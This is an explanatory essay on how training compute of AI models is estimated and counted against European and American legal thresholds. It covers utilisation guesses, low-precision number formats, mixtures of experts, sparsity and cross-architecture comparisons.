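Most developers of leading models don't publish their numbers of parameters, tokens or chip-hours, so outsiders have to infer them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the research group's database of AI models, sets out three approaches. The group prefers to count operations from the architecture when enough details are public. Otherwise it uses the hardware method or, as a last resort, estimates compute from test scores.

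With the hardware method, Epoch AI often has to guess the utilisation, and takes 30–50% as typical of large runs. In a separate cost analysis, it assumed 15–35% for some recent runs by Chinese developers. Assuming 40%, the middle of the first range, gives a compute estimate 60% higher than assuming 25%, the middle of the second.

*BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting language models to a different way of generating text, shows how far off such a guess can be. It uses the parameters and tokens of an earlier model, LLaDA, and an assumed utilisation of 40% to predict that training took about 77,500 GPU-hours. LLaDA's developers reported 130,000, which would mean a utilisation of 24% if the operation count were right. But LLaDA's training was unusual in ways that the six-operation rule doesn't capture, so extra arithmetic may explain some of the difference. An outsider usually can't tell whether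 the additional hours came from lower utilisation or more arithmetic.

The number format may be uncertain too. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single V100 chip, but its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix circuits. Epoch AI estimates that these unknowns could change the compute total by a factor of four.

Epoch AI can estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's scores. This assumes that the model's developer got about as much ability out of each operation as the other developers did. If its methods were better, the estimate will be too high. Because these estimates assume that compute predicts ability, using them as evidence for that would be circular,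 and Epoch AI warns users to leave them out of any such analysis.

Epoch AI grades its estimates as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Each grade has a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time: a factor of three either way for confident estimates, ten for likely ones and about 31 for speculative ones. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A speculative estimate of 5 × 10^25 would have a range of 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27, which includes both the European and the American thresholds.

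Developers have sometimes corrected outside estimates of training compute, and Anthropic has corrected them downwards. Willison (2025) reports that the company contacted a commentator to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) states that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped lead the 2020 study behind the six-operation rule. Outsiders are likely to overestimate a model's compute if they judge it by the model's abilities while training methods are improving quickly.

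### How far two honest counts can differ

The uncertainty is much smaller for two engineers with full access to the records of one dense run. The table shows what they could report for Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth row is hypothetical, since Meta avoided recomputation for most of the run, and the last row leaves out utilisation.

| Method | Total (FLOP) | Relative to the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1 |
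| The same with attention, as Nvidia counts it | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.09 |
| GPU-hours × peak rate × Meta's utilisation | 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 | 1.10 to 1.25 |
| All executed operations, with attention and full recomputation | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.45 |
| GPU-hours × peak rate | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.9 |

If both engineers follow the Commission's guidelines, their totals should agree to within about 25%. If one uses the simple rule to count only the operations the training needs and the other counts everything the chips executed, their totals can differ by a factor of about 1.5, and either engineer could defend their total under the American acts.

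A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the 3.6-fold difference in work per tick between the G4 and the Pentium 4, and it affects few models. It leaves unclear whether a dense run crosses the American threshold only if the simple rule puts the run's total between about 7 × 10^25 and 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the American one on every count that accounts for utilisation.

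## Is a 4-bit operation worth as much as a 16-bit one?

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers, so the hardware method used the H100's 16-bit peak rate. The same chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and some newer chips are four to six times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The laws count each operation once, whatever the format, so totals are comparable across formats only if a model learns about as much from a low-precision operation as from a high-precision one. Engineers have tested this by training the same model in two formats.

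### What a number loses with its bits

A floating-point format divides its bits into a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent sets the range, which is how large or small a number can be. The fraction sets the accuracy, which is how close together neighbouring numbers lie. The table shows the value that each of six formats stores for 3.3, and how fast an H100 works in each format.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | 3.3 becomes | H100 peak rate (trillion operations per second) |
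|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.29999995 | 67 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.296875 | 989 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 3.5 | 1,979 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 3.25 | 1,979 |
| INT8 | none | none | 127 | 3 | 1,979 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | no support |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but less precision. FP8 has two versions, one with more range and one with more precision. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. INT8 stores whole numbers, which are evenly spaced, so it is relatively coarse for small values.

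NVIDIA's product page lists twice these rates for the 8-bit and 16-bit formats because it counts multiplications that the chip skips, a shortcut that training generally can't use. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complains in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the data sheet doesn't explain this and "you just have to know". The FP32 rate is so low because the chip does that arithmetic outside its fast matrix circuits.

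Halving the bits roughly doubles the peak rate, partly because the circuits get smaller. In long multiplication, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other. A BF16 number has eight significant binary digits (seven stored, plus a leading 1 that isn't stored), so multiplying two of them takes 64 digit products. An E4M3 number has four, so the multiplication takes only 16, and more multipliers fit on the same area of silicon. The same wires can also carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones to the multipliers. Because that supply only doubles, chipmakers have usually just doubled the rate, although the multipliers shrink by more than half.

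Without scaling, FP4 would turn most of the numbers in a model into zero, because they are much smaller than 0.5, its smallest positive value. Chips therefore handle numbers in small blocks that share a scale factor. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, each block has 16 numbers and an 8-bit scale. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. Dividing it by a scale of 0.002 gives 6. A neighbour of 0.0065 becomes 3.25, which rounds to 3, so the chip treats it as 0.006. The scale adds half a bit per number, so a "4-bit" number takes about 4.5 bits.

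### The same machines on both sides of the line

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, the total is

20,000 × 7.776 million × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A forum commentator's rule of thumb, in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, gives almost the same figure. By this rule, an H100 performs 10^21 FLOP a month at this utilisation, so 20,000 chips would perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP in three months.

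With 8-bit numbers, the peak rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second and the total is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Both runs use the same machines for the same number of days, but only the 8-bit run exceeds California's threshold of 10^26.

The 8-bit run crosses the threshold only if it is at least 1.6 times as fast in practice. That speedup isn't certain, because chips also spend time converting numbers and moving data. The technical note *low precision training* reports that speedups on the H100 vary widely with the method, since the chip has no built-in support for giving small blocks of numbers their own scale factors.

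Multiplying each run's total by the number of bits in its format removes the difference. This gives 6.2 × 10^25 × 16 for the 16-bit run and 1.2 × 10^26 × 8 for the 8-bit run, both about 9.8 × 10^26 when calculated from the unrounded totals. US export controls on chips have used a weighting of this kind. The weighted total tracks cost as well as machine time. Clark put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at $69 million, assuming 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. With 16-bit numbers, the same assumptions give about $140 million.

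But the two runs produce different models. If the models are the same size, the 8-bit run trains on twice as much text. A weighted total gives no credit for that extra training, while an unweighted total counts it the same as 16-bit training.

### How much quality low precision costs

Engineers compare runs by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model finished 16-bit training with a loss of 2.265, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 10.4%. The best 4-bit version finished with a loss of 2.290, which is 1.1% higher and corresponds to a probability of 10.1%.

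An early attempt to find a general rule came from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. They trained 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, most of them with up to 220 million parameters and 26 billion tokens. They found that a model with N parameters and a precision of P bits learned like a 16-bit model with fewer parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

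Here γ is a constant that describes how sensitive the model is to rounding. If γ is 2.5, a value chosen for illustration, the model's effective parameter count is 99.5% of its actual count at 16 bits, 88% at 8 bits and 51% at 4 bits.

Kumar and colleagues measured compute with a separate formula, 6/16 × parameters × tokens × bits, which is the six-operation rule weighted by precision. Using both formulas, they found that 7 to 8 bits gave the best model for a given amount of compute. They warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger to reach the same loss. They called their results suggestive because they used a single architecture and measured only loss. They rounded numbers only in the forward pass, and mostly to integers.

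DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, soon used 8-bit training on a much larger scale. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using FP8 for the large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic. More sensitive parts, such as attention and the final output, stay at 16 or 32 bits, and so does the master copy of the parameters. Small groups of numbers share scale factors, so that one extreme value doesn't make the rounding of thousands of others less accurate. The chips added up FP8 products with only about 14 bits of accuracy, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek therefore moved the running sums to 32-bit registers after every 128 products.

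To test the method, DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model on about 0.9 trillion, each in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats. The 8-bit loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss. When the engineers made one set of numbers in the backward pass share scale factors across larger groups, the 16-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning its loss rose instead of falling.

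*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's need for custom software as evidence that earlier 8-bit methods weren't stable enough to save money. It argues that each new method needs rigorous testing against 16-bit training. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says that no open-source large model before DeepSeek-V3 had used FP8 for training.

Nvidia extended the approach to 4 bits in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. About 16% of the main layers stayed at 16 bits. The engineers also mixed the numbers in each block before rounding, to spread out extreme values, and rounded some of them up or down at random. Random rounding turns 3.25 into 3 three times out of four and into 4 the other time, so the errors average out. Removing any of these measures increased the loss.

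The baseline for this model was 8-bit training, not 16-bit. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher than the baseline's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It did slightly better at mathematics and about three points worse at coding, a gap Nvidia thinks may be noise.

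Better methods have since narrowed the gap. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced it from 0.94% to 0.59% by treating extreme values separately. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several methods and tested them on a dense model and a mixture of experts. When they trained models three times with the same method, the final training losses differed by at most about 0.06%. The 4-bit gaps are therefore too large to be due to chance. Even a gap of 0.25% probably would be, although DeepSeek attributed differences of that size to chance.

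*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) used 4-bit numbers even for attention and for the step that updates the parameters, which other methods keep at higher precision. The resulting model's average accuracy on standard tests was 0.1 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model's.

The largest test is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture of experts with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Its first training run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-operation rule, applied to the active parameters. That is two-thirds of the European threshold. Nvidia took saved copies of the model from three points in training, trained each for another 74 billion tokens at 16 bits, and compared the losses. It didn't train a second copy at 16 bits from the start, so the test measures the gain from a late switch and may understate the difference from using 16 bits throughout.

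| Test | Model and training text | Low-precision format | Increase in loss over 16-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 16B on 1.33 trillion tokens; 230B on 0.9 trillion | 8-bit | under 0.25% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8B on 1 trillion tokens | 4-bit | 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8B on 1 trillion tokens | 4-bit | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30B (3B active) on 1 trillion tokens | 4-bit | under 0.81% |
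| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3B on 64 billion tokens | 4-bit | 0.84% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550B (55B active) on 20 trillion tokens | 4-bit | under 0.4% on average, against 16-bit branches |

The gap seems to be smaller in larger runs. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) also found that the 4-bit penalty in a series of small models shrank as training compute grew but didn't disappear.

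### What one operation is worth

A 1% increase in loss can take a lot of training to undo, because loss falls slowly and some text is impossible to predict. Nvidia's 8B test gives a rough estimate of how much. The engineers also tried MXFP4, an older 4-bit format with larger blocks and coarser scale factors than NVFP4. Its loss gap to 16-bit training was about one percentage point larger than NVFP4's, and it needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

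If each percentage point takes 36% more tokens to make up, NVFP4 would need about 59% more to close its 1.5% gap. An average operation in the 4-bit run would then be worth about 0.63 of a 16-bit operation. The figure for the same kind of model is about 0.69 with the improved method of Agrusa and colleagues. The conversion rate comes from one model, though, and may differ for larger ones.

The unweighted count gives such an operation a value of 1. Weighting by bits gives about 0.36, since roughly 85% of the main layers used 4 bits and the rest used 16. For the 2025 method, the unweighted count is too high by a factor of 1.6 and the weighted count is too low by a factor of 1.7. The unweighted count is closer for the 2026 method, and closer still for 8-bit training, because a gap of 0.25% corresponds to only about 8% more tokens. All these errors are much smaller than the factor of 3.6 between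 a clock tick of the G4 and one of the Pentium 4.

The unweighted count is therefore the better guide to a model's ability, as long as the developer uses a method that works. The weighted count better reflects how much hardware a run used, but only on chips whose speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved. Nvidia's GB300 chip is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so even after weighting, a 4-bit run on it scores 1.5 times as much as a 16-bit run of the same length.

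Weighting a legal threshold by bits would also make it easy to evade. A run of 2 × 10^26 16-bit operations is well above a threshold of 10^26. If the developer switched 85% of the arithmetic to 4 bits, the weighted total would fall to about 7 × 10^25, while the model would be only slightly worse. An unweighted threshold creates a weak incentive to use 16 bits instead. A developer who wants to stay just below it gets a little more out of each operation at 16 bits, but pays for two to four times as much machine time.

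Low-precision training sometimes fails, and when it does, the unweighted count can badly overstate a model's ability. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* includes two runs that used 4 bits in all 112 eligible layers. One used the paper's own format and finished with a loss of 2.309, about 2% above 16-bit training. The other used NVFP4 without its usual protections and finished at 2.442, nearly 8% above 16-bit training, after repeated spikes in the loss. Agrusa and colleagues trained an 8B model with 4 bits in every layer, and it diverged after about 300 billion tokens.

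Weighting by bits wouldn't correct this. The two runs in the UE5M3 comparison performed about the same number of operations at the same precision, so their weighted totals would also be about the same. They differed in method, which a regulator can't infer from the number of bits. Such failures are unlikely to matter much for the laws, because a developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a run watches the loss and can resume from a saved copy at higher precision.

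### Which operations did the Claude estimates mean?

Public estimates often leave out the number format. That matters only for the hardware method, where the format determines the peak rate. An outsider who knew the chips, days and utilisation of the 20,000-chip run, but not its format, couldn't tell whether it crossed California's threshold.

Epoch AI's database counts each operation equally, whatever its precision, and includes integer operations for older models that relied on them. When a developer doesn't report the number format, Epoch AI often guesses it from the date and the type of organisation. For example, it assumed 16-bit numbers for OpenAI's ImageGPT because a major company had trained it in 2020. Epoch AI records formats using a language model, which was wrong for 4% of the 192 models in a validation set.

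The ambiguity came up in December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that most of its Claude models that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The statement, as IT之家 reported it, doesn't mention a number format. This makes no legal difference, because a total below 10^26 is below the threshold in any format. But the format matters for working out what hardware Anthropic used. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 16 bits and 35 million at 8 bits.

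In a reply to backslashN's forum post about the disclosure, Vladimir_Nesov revised an earlier guess that Claude Opus 4.x, one of Anthropic's larger models, was trained with 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations, equivalent to the work of about 50,000 H100s. The disclosure suggested a total about four times lower, in what Vladimir_Nesov called "FLOPs of undeterminate nature". Vladimir_Nesov now thinks Anthropic probably trained the model at 16 bits, with the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. So the hardware estimate fell only by a factor of two, while the operation count fell by a factor of four.

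On newer chips, a training run with fewer operations can take more machine time if those operations use more bits. According to the same reply, Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The reply also lowers a forecast for a 2027 model from 6 × 10^27 8-bit operations to 1.5 × 10^27 16-bit operations. At equal utilisation on Rubin chips, the lower total would take about 10% more machine time. If 8-bit operations contribute nearly as much to training as 16-bit ones, the lower total would also provide only about a quarter as much training.

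## Does an operation buy the same ability in every architecture?

When the training method works, a 4-bit operation adds about two-thirds as much to a model's ability as a 16-bit one. Architecture can change how much an operation adds by much more. The most common alternative to a dense model is the mixture of experts, which also makes operations harder to count because most of its parameters aren't used for any given token.

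### Counting operations in a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts replaces many of the large blocks of parameters in a dense model with sets of smaller ones, called experts. Each set has a router, which multiplies the numbers that represent a token by its own parameters to score each expert. The token goes only to the highest-scoring experts, and the model adds up their outputs. In MAI-Base-1, the base model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), each router picks 8 of 512 experts for a token and may pick a different eight for the next.

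Such a model therefore has two sizes. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its first training run used 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-operation rule gives very different results for the two sizes:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

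The lower total is a third of the European threshold, and the higher one is six times the threshold. The lower total is correct because a chip performs no operations with the parameters of unselected experts, so Epoch AI counts only the active experts. The usual rule assumes that every parameter is used to process every token, as *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) notes.

A developer could still get this wrong by following the European Commission's formula too literally, since it defines model size as the "total number of model parameters". The guidelines give the formula only for "some dense" language models, but none of their worked examples shows how to handle a mixture of experts.

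The mistake would be even larger for MAI-Base-1, which has 34.7 billion active parameters out of 962 billion and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning, below the European threshold, while counting all of them gives 1.9 × 10^26, above even the Californian one.

The routers also add a little arithmetic. In MAI-Base-1, half of the 78 layers have a router, each with about 6,656 × 512 = 3.4 million parameters. Together the routers make up about 0.4% of the active parameters, well within the Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance for approximations.

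### What the inactive parameters contribute

The inactive parameters add to the model's ability without adding to the operation count for a token. Each expert learns from the tokens it receives, so the full model can store more than a dense model that performs the same number of operations.

To measure the advantage, engineers train dense models and mixtures of experts with various amounts of compute and compare how much each design needs to reach the same loss. The Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group calls the ratio "efficiency leverage":

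efficiency leverage = compute of the dense model ÷ compute of the mixture of experts.

A leverage of 2 means that the mixture of experts needs half as much compute. *SMELT* (2026) expresses the same comparison as the share of compute saved, so a leverage of 7 is a saving of 86%.

*Every FLOP Counts* (Ling team, 2025) found an average leverage of about 3 for runs between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The team then trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to study the effect of design more closely in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In one set of experiments, they increased the number of experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the operations per token constant. The loss fell as the share of active experts fell, and it was lowest when only 0.8% were active. Leverage also increased with the compute budget.

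From these results they predicted a leverage of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model with about 3% of its experts active. To test this, they trained a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters (17.5 billion in total) and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. By the six-operation rule, the mixture of experts took about 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP and the dense model about 3.7 × 10^22. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01.

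The two models also had similar average scores on standard tests, 45.5 for the mixture of experts and 44.0 for the dense model, but they differed widely on some tests. On HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, the mixture of experts scored 51.8 and the dense model 35.4. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the mixture of experts scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0. A factor of 7 therefore describes average performance well but may be badly wrong for a particular ability.

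Other estimates of the advantage vary. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a factor of 2, based on earlier studies. Ludziejewski and colleagues reported more than 10 in 2024, for a sparser design. In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage shrinks in larger models. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to training all models on the same amount of text, because a mixture of experts uses its compute best with fewer operations per token and more tokens.

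Researchers also disagree about whether the advantage grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives from theory that loss falls with active parameters at the same rate as in dense models, and that extra experts mainly change the constants in the formula. If so, the advantage would be roughly the same at every scale. Tian and colleagues' formula instead implies that the advantage grows by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute. A leverage of 7 at 10^22 FLOP would become about 14 at 10^25, but they fitted the formula to runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

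Even a constant leverage of 7 would matter for the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 activates about the same share of its parameters as the Ling team's test model. If it has the same leverage, its 3.3 × 10^24 training FLOP would be equivalent to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a dense model, which is above the European threshold. DeepSeek's own tests are consistent with this. Before post-training, DeepSeek-V3 beat the dense Llama 3.1 405B on most of them, although Llama's training took over 11 times as many operations. Better data and training methods probably explain part of that gap.

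### Costs that the count leaves out

Since extra experts improve a model without adding operations, a developer who wants to stay below a threshold has a reason to add them. The main drawback is the memory they need. At 16 bits per number, the 962 billion parameters of MAI-Base-1 take up about 1.9 terabytes, which would fill 24 H100 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. A dense model with the same number of active parameters would fit on one. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) points out that a FLOP budget leaves out memory, and argues that the best number of experts depends on it.

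A design that needs more operations can still take less time. Microsoft AI compared its design, which alternates layers of experts with dense layers, with a version that has experts in every layer, one of them shared by all tokens. To match that version's results, the alternating design needed 3% more operations but 18% less time, probably because tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, and the alternating design has half as many layers where this happens. A developer who cares about time will choose the alternating design even though each operation achieves slightly less.

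### Multiplying by zero

Developers can also make a model sparse by setting individual parameters to zero. A chip can then skip the multiplications by zero if it can find them with little extra work.

Nvidia's chips do this for a regular pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Suppose the parameters are 0.5, 0, 0 and −1.2, and the inputs are 2, 7, 3 and 1. The full calculation takes four multiplications and gives 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.2. The chip stores only 0.5 and −1.2, along with their positions. It picks out the matching inputs, 2 and 1, and gets the same answer with two multiplications.

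The chip now finishes in half the time. Nvidia credits it with all four multiplications, which doubles the advertised peak rate.

The gain is often smaller in practice. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports tests on an A100 of the matrix multiplications in a trained language model with a billion parameters, using 8-bit integers. The 2:4 pattern made them 1.16 times as fast when the chip processed 64 tokens at once and twice as fast at 8,192. Training benefits less often, partly because the parameters keep changing and the developer has to keep forcing half of them to zero. The backward pass also uses the table of parameters with its rows and columns swapped, and the zeros may not fit the pattern after the swap.

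The doubled rate causes an error in the hardware method only if the developer combines it with the wrong utilisation. An H100 that performs 396 trillion FLOP/s runs at 40% of its ordinary peak rate, or 20% of the doubled one, and either pair gives the correct total. Combining the doubled rate with 40% gives twice the correct total, and half of the multiplications counted never happened.

Multiplications by zero are a harder case when the chip does perform them. Much research on sparse training simulates sparsity on ordinary hardware. In *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026), for example, the software stores every parameter and uses a mask to set some to zero. The paper reports theoretical savings in FLOP, but its software doesn't skip the zeros, and the paper shows no gain in speed.

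Sparse training could save a lot of operations if chips supported it. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained small language models with up to 94% of the parameters at zero. They changed which parameters were zero during training so that the updates reached more of the model. When text was limited, the best sparse models matched dense ones while using 8 to 10 times fewer operations, counting only nonzero parameters.

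Part of the saving comes from getting more out of repeated text. Wu and colleagues use this formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

effective text = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of times the model rereads it, and R* describes how slowly rereading loses its value. The estimated R* is 4.4 for dense models and 6.9 for sparse models with half their parameters at zero. After 16 passes through the same text (R = 15), a dense model learns as much as it would from one pass through 5.3 times as much unique text. For the sparse model, the figure is 7.1 times. Both models use 16 times as many operations as they would for a single pass, so operations on repeated text contribute much less to learning, on average, than operations on new text.

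Whether a law applies to a model could depend on whether multiplications by zero performed in training count toward the total. Suppose 87.5% of a model's parameters are zero at any time, and training takes 2 × 10^24 operations on the nonzero parameters. If the chips multiply by the zeros too, they perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold, while 2 × 10^24 is far below it. The European Commission tells developers to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which is a good argument for leaving the zeros out. The American acts have no such principle, and a multiplication by zero is an operation in the ordinary sense.

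### Other ways of reading and writing text

Nearly all leading language models, including mixtures of experts, are Transformers, which rely on attention. Several newer designs try to avoid the many comparisons that attention makes on long texts.

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. In MAI-Base-1, five of every six layers compare a token only with those in a 512-token window, and the sixth compares it with the whole context. For a token at position 256,000, six layers with full attention would make about 1,536,000 comparisons. Six layers of MAI-Base-1 make about 259,000, a sixth as many. Sparse attention has little effect on the total arithmetic for short contexts, because attention is then a small share of it.

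Recurrent designs, which include state-space models, replace attention's comparisons between tokens with a fixed-size summary that the model updates after each token. Hybrids combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention. *Complex KDA* (2026) compared Transformers with recurrent and hybrid models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The recurrent and hybrid models had an advantage, but in small models it declined as the number of training tokens per parameter grew very large. Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. A hybrid's advantage therefore depends on the ratio of text to parameters as well as on the design.

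Diffusion language models such as LLaDA are trained to predict a randomly hidden share of the tokens from the rest. They get a prediction error to learn from only at the hidden tokens, which are about half of all tokens on average, while an ordinary model gets one at every token. The six-operation rule doesn't reflect this difference and gives both models the same total if they have equal numbers of parameters and tokens. A diffusion model doesn't necessarily learn only half as much, since it can use the tokens on both sides of a hidden one, and different tokens are hidden each time a text is repeated.

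### Why no single conversion factor exists

If a mixture of experts always needed a seventh of the compute that a dense model needs to reach the same ability, a regulator could multiply its total by seven to compare the two. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether such factors stay the same as training grows. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before Transformers appeared in 2017. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate for each design and subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove.

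LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extrapolating these curves gives a factor of about 77 for the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. For the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated factor is 352, even for an early Transformer whose developer splits the compute poorly between parameters and text.

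The reason lies in the shape of the curves. For each design, the remaining loss falls roughly as a power of compute C:

remaining loss = a × C^(−α)

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues found an α of 0.093 for their Transformers, so each halving takes about 1,700 times as much compute. If another design had an α of 0.08, each halving would take about 5,800 times as much, and the ratio between the compute the two designs need to reach the same loss would grow by a factor of 3.4 with each halving. The ratio stays constant only if both designs have the same α.

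Some changes do leave α almost unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four improvements made since 2017, and the two curves had nearly the same slope. A fixed factor would work for that pair. But multiplying the factors for individual improvements can overstate their combined effect. The gains that the researchers measured one at a time, including the change from LSTM to Transformer, implied a combined gain of 21.7, but the actual gain was 7.9.

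An architecture's measured advantage also depends on the reference model. If a developer trains a larger mixture of experts every year, the advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because the Transformer's lead over LSTMs increases with scale. Their advantage over dense Transformers doesn't grow if it is a factor of 2 at every scale, as Gundlach and colleagues assume.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that these results "show conclusively" that a model with one multiplier is wrong. Its extreme alternative sets capability equal to min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100, a run with T = 10 gets 10 units of capability from each unit of compute, and a run with T = 1,000 gets 100. Raising A further would not help the smaller run, because it has too little compute to use better algorithms.

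"Conclusively" is too strong, because the largest models in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than today's and the factor of 352 depends on extending the curves over several powers of ten. Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since few researchers have looked for them. Earlier studies found little difference in slope between architectures, but a 2021 study of speech models also found steeper curves for Transformers than for LSTMs. Tian and colleagues found that the lead of mixtures of experts over dense models grew with scale, while Microsoft AI observed that the benefits of many smaller changes often shrink as runs get larger. Advantages that grow or shrink with scale are evidence against a fixed factor.

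| Comparison | Source | Size of the test | Saving in compute at equal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts against dense | *Every FLOP Counts* | 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP | about 3 times on average |
| Mixture of experts against dense | Tian and colleagues | 5.1 × 10^21 against 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | over 7 times |
| Sparse parameters against dense, with limited text | Wu and colleagues | up to 2.6 billion unique tokens | 8 to 10 times |
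| Transformer against LSTM | Gundlach and colleagues | remaining loss of 3.4 | 7.9 times |
| Transformer against LSTM | Gundlach and colleagues | remaining loss of 2.5 | 29 times |

No one is likely to train an LSTM with 10^25 FLOP, so the largest factors have little practical importance for the laws. The factor for mixtures of experts matters because companies build both these and dense models. It is 7, about twice the factor of 3.6 between a clock tick of the G4 and one of the Pentium 4. The operation count is therefore a worse guide here than clock rate was in Apple's demonstration, although it has the advantage that thresholds separate models whose operation counts span several powers of ten.

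### Comparing a protein model with a language model

All the factors above depend on giving two designs the same text and comparing how well they predict it. A protein model and a language model share no such test. A protein model typically learns to predict amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so random guessing gives a loss of 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). MAI-Base-1 predicts tokens from a vocabulary of 200,019, for which random guessing gives a loss of 12.2. A loss of 2.5 would be slightly better than chance for the protein model and far better than chance for the language model, so a compute ratio "at equal loss" would be meaningless for this pair.

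The same problem arises when comparing vision and language models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists estimates of 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP for LVM-3B, a vision model, and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3 70B, a language model. By these estimates, Llama 3 70B used about 830 times as much training compute, but it can't process images.

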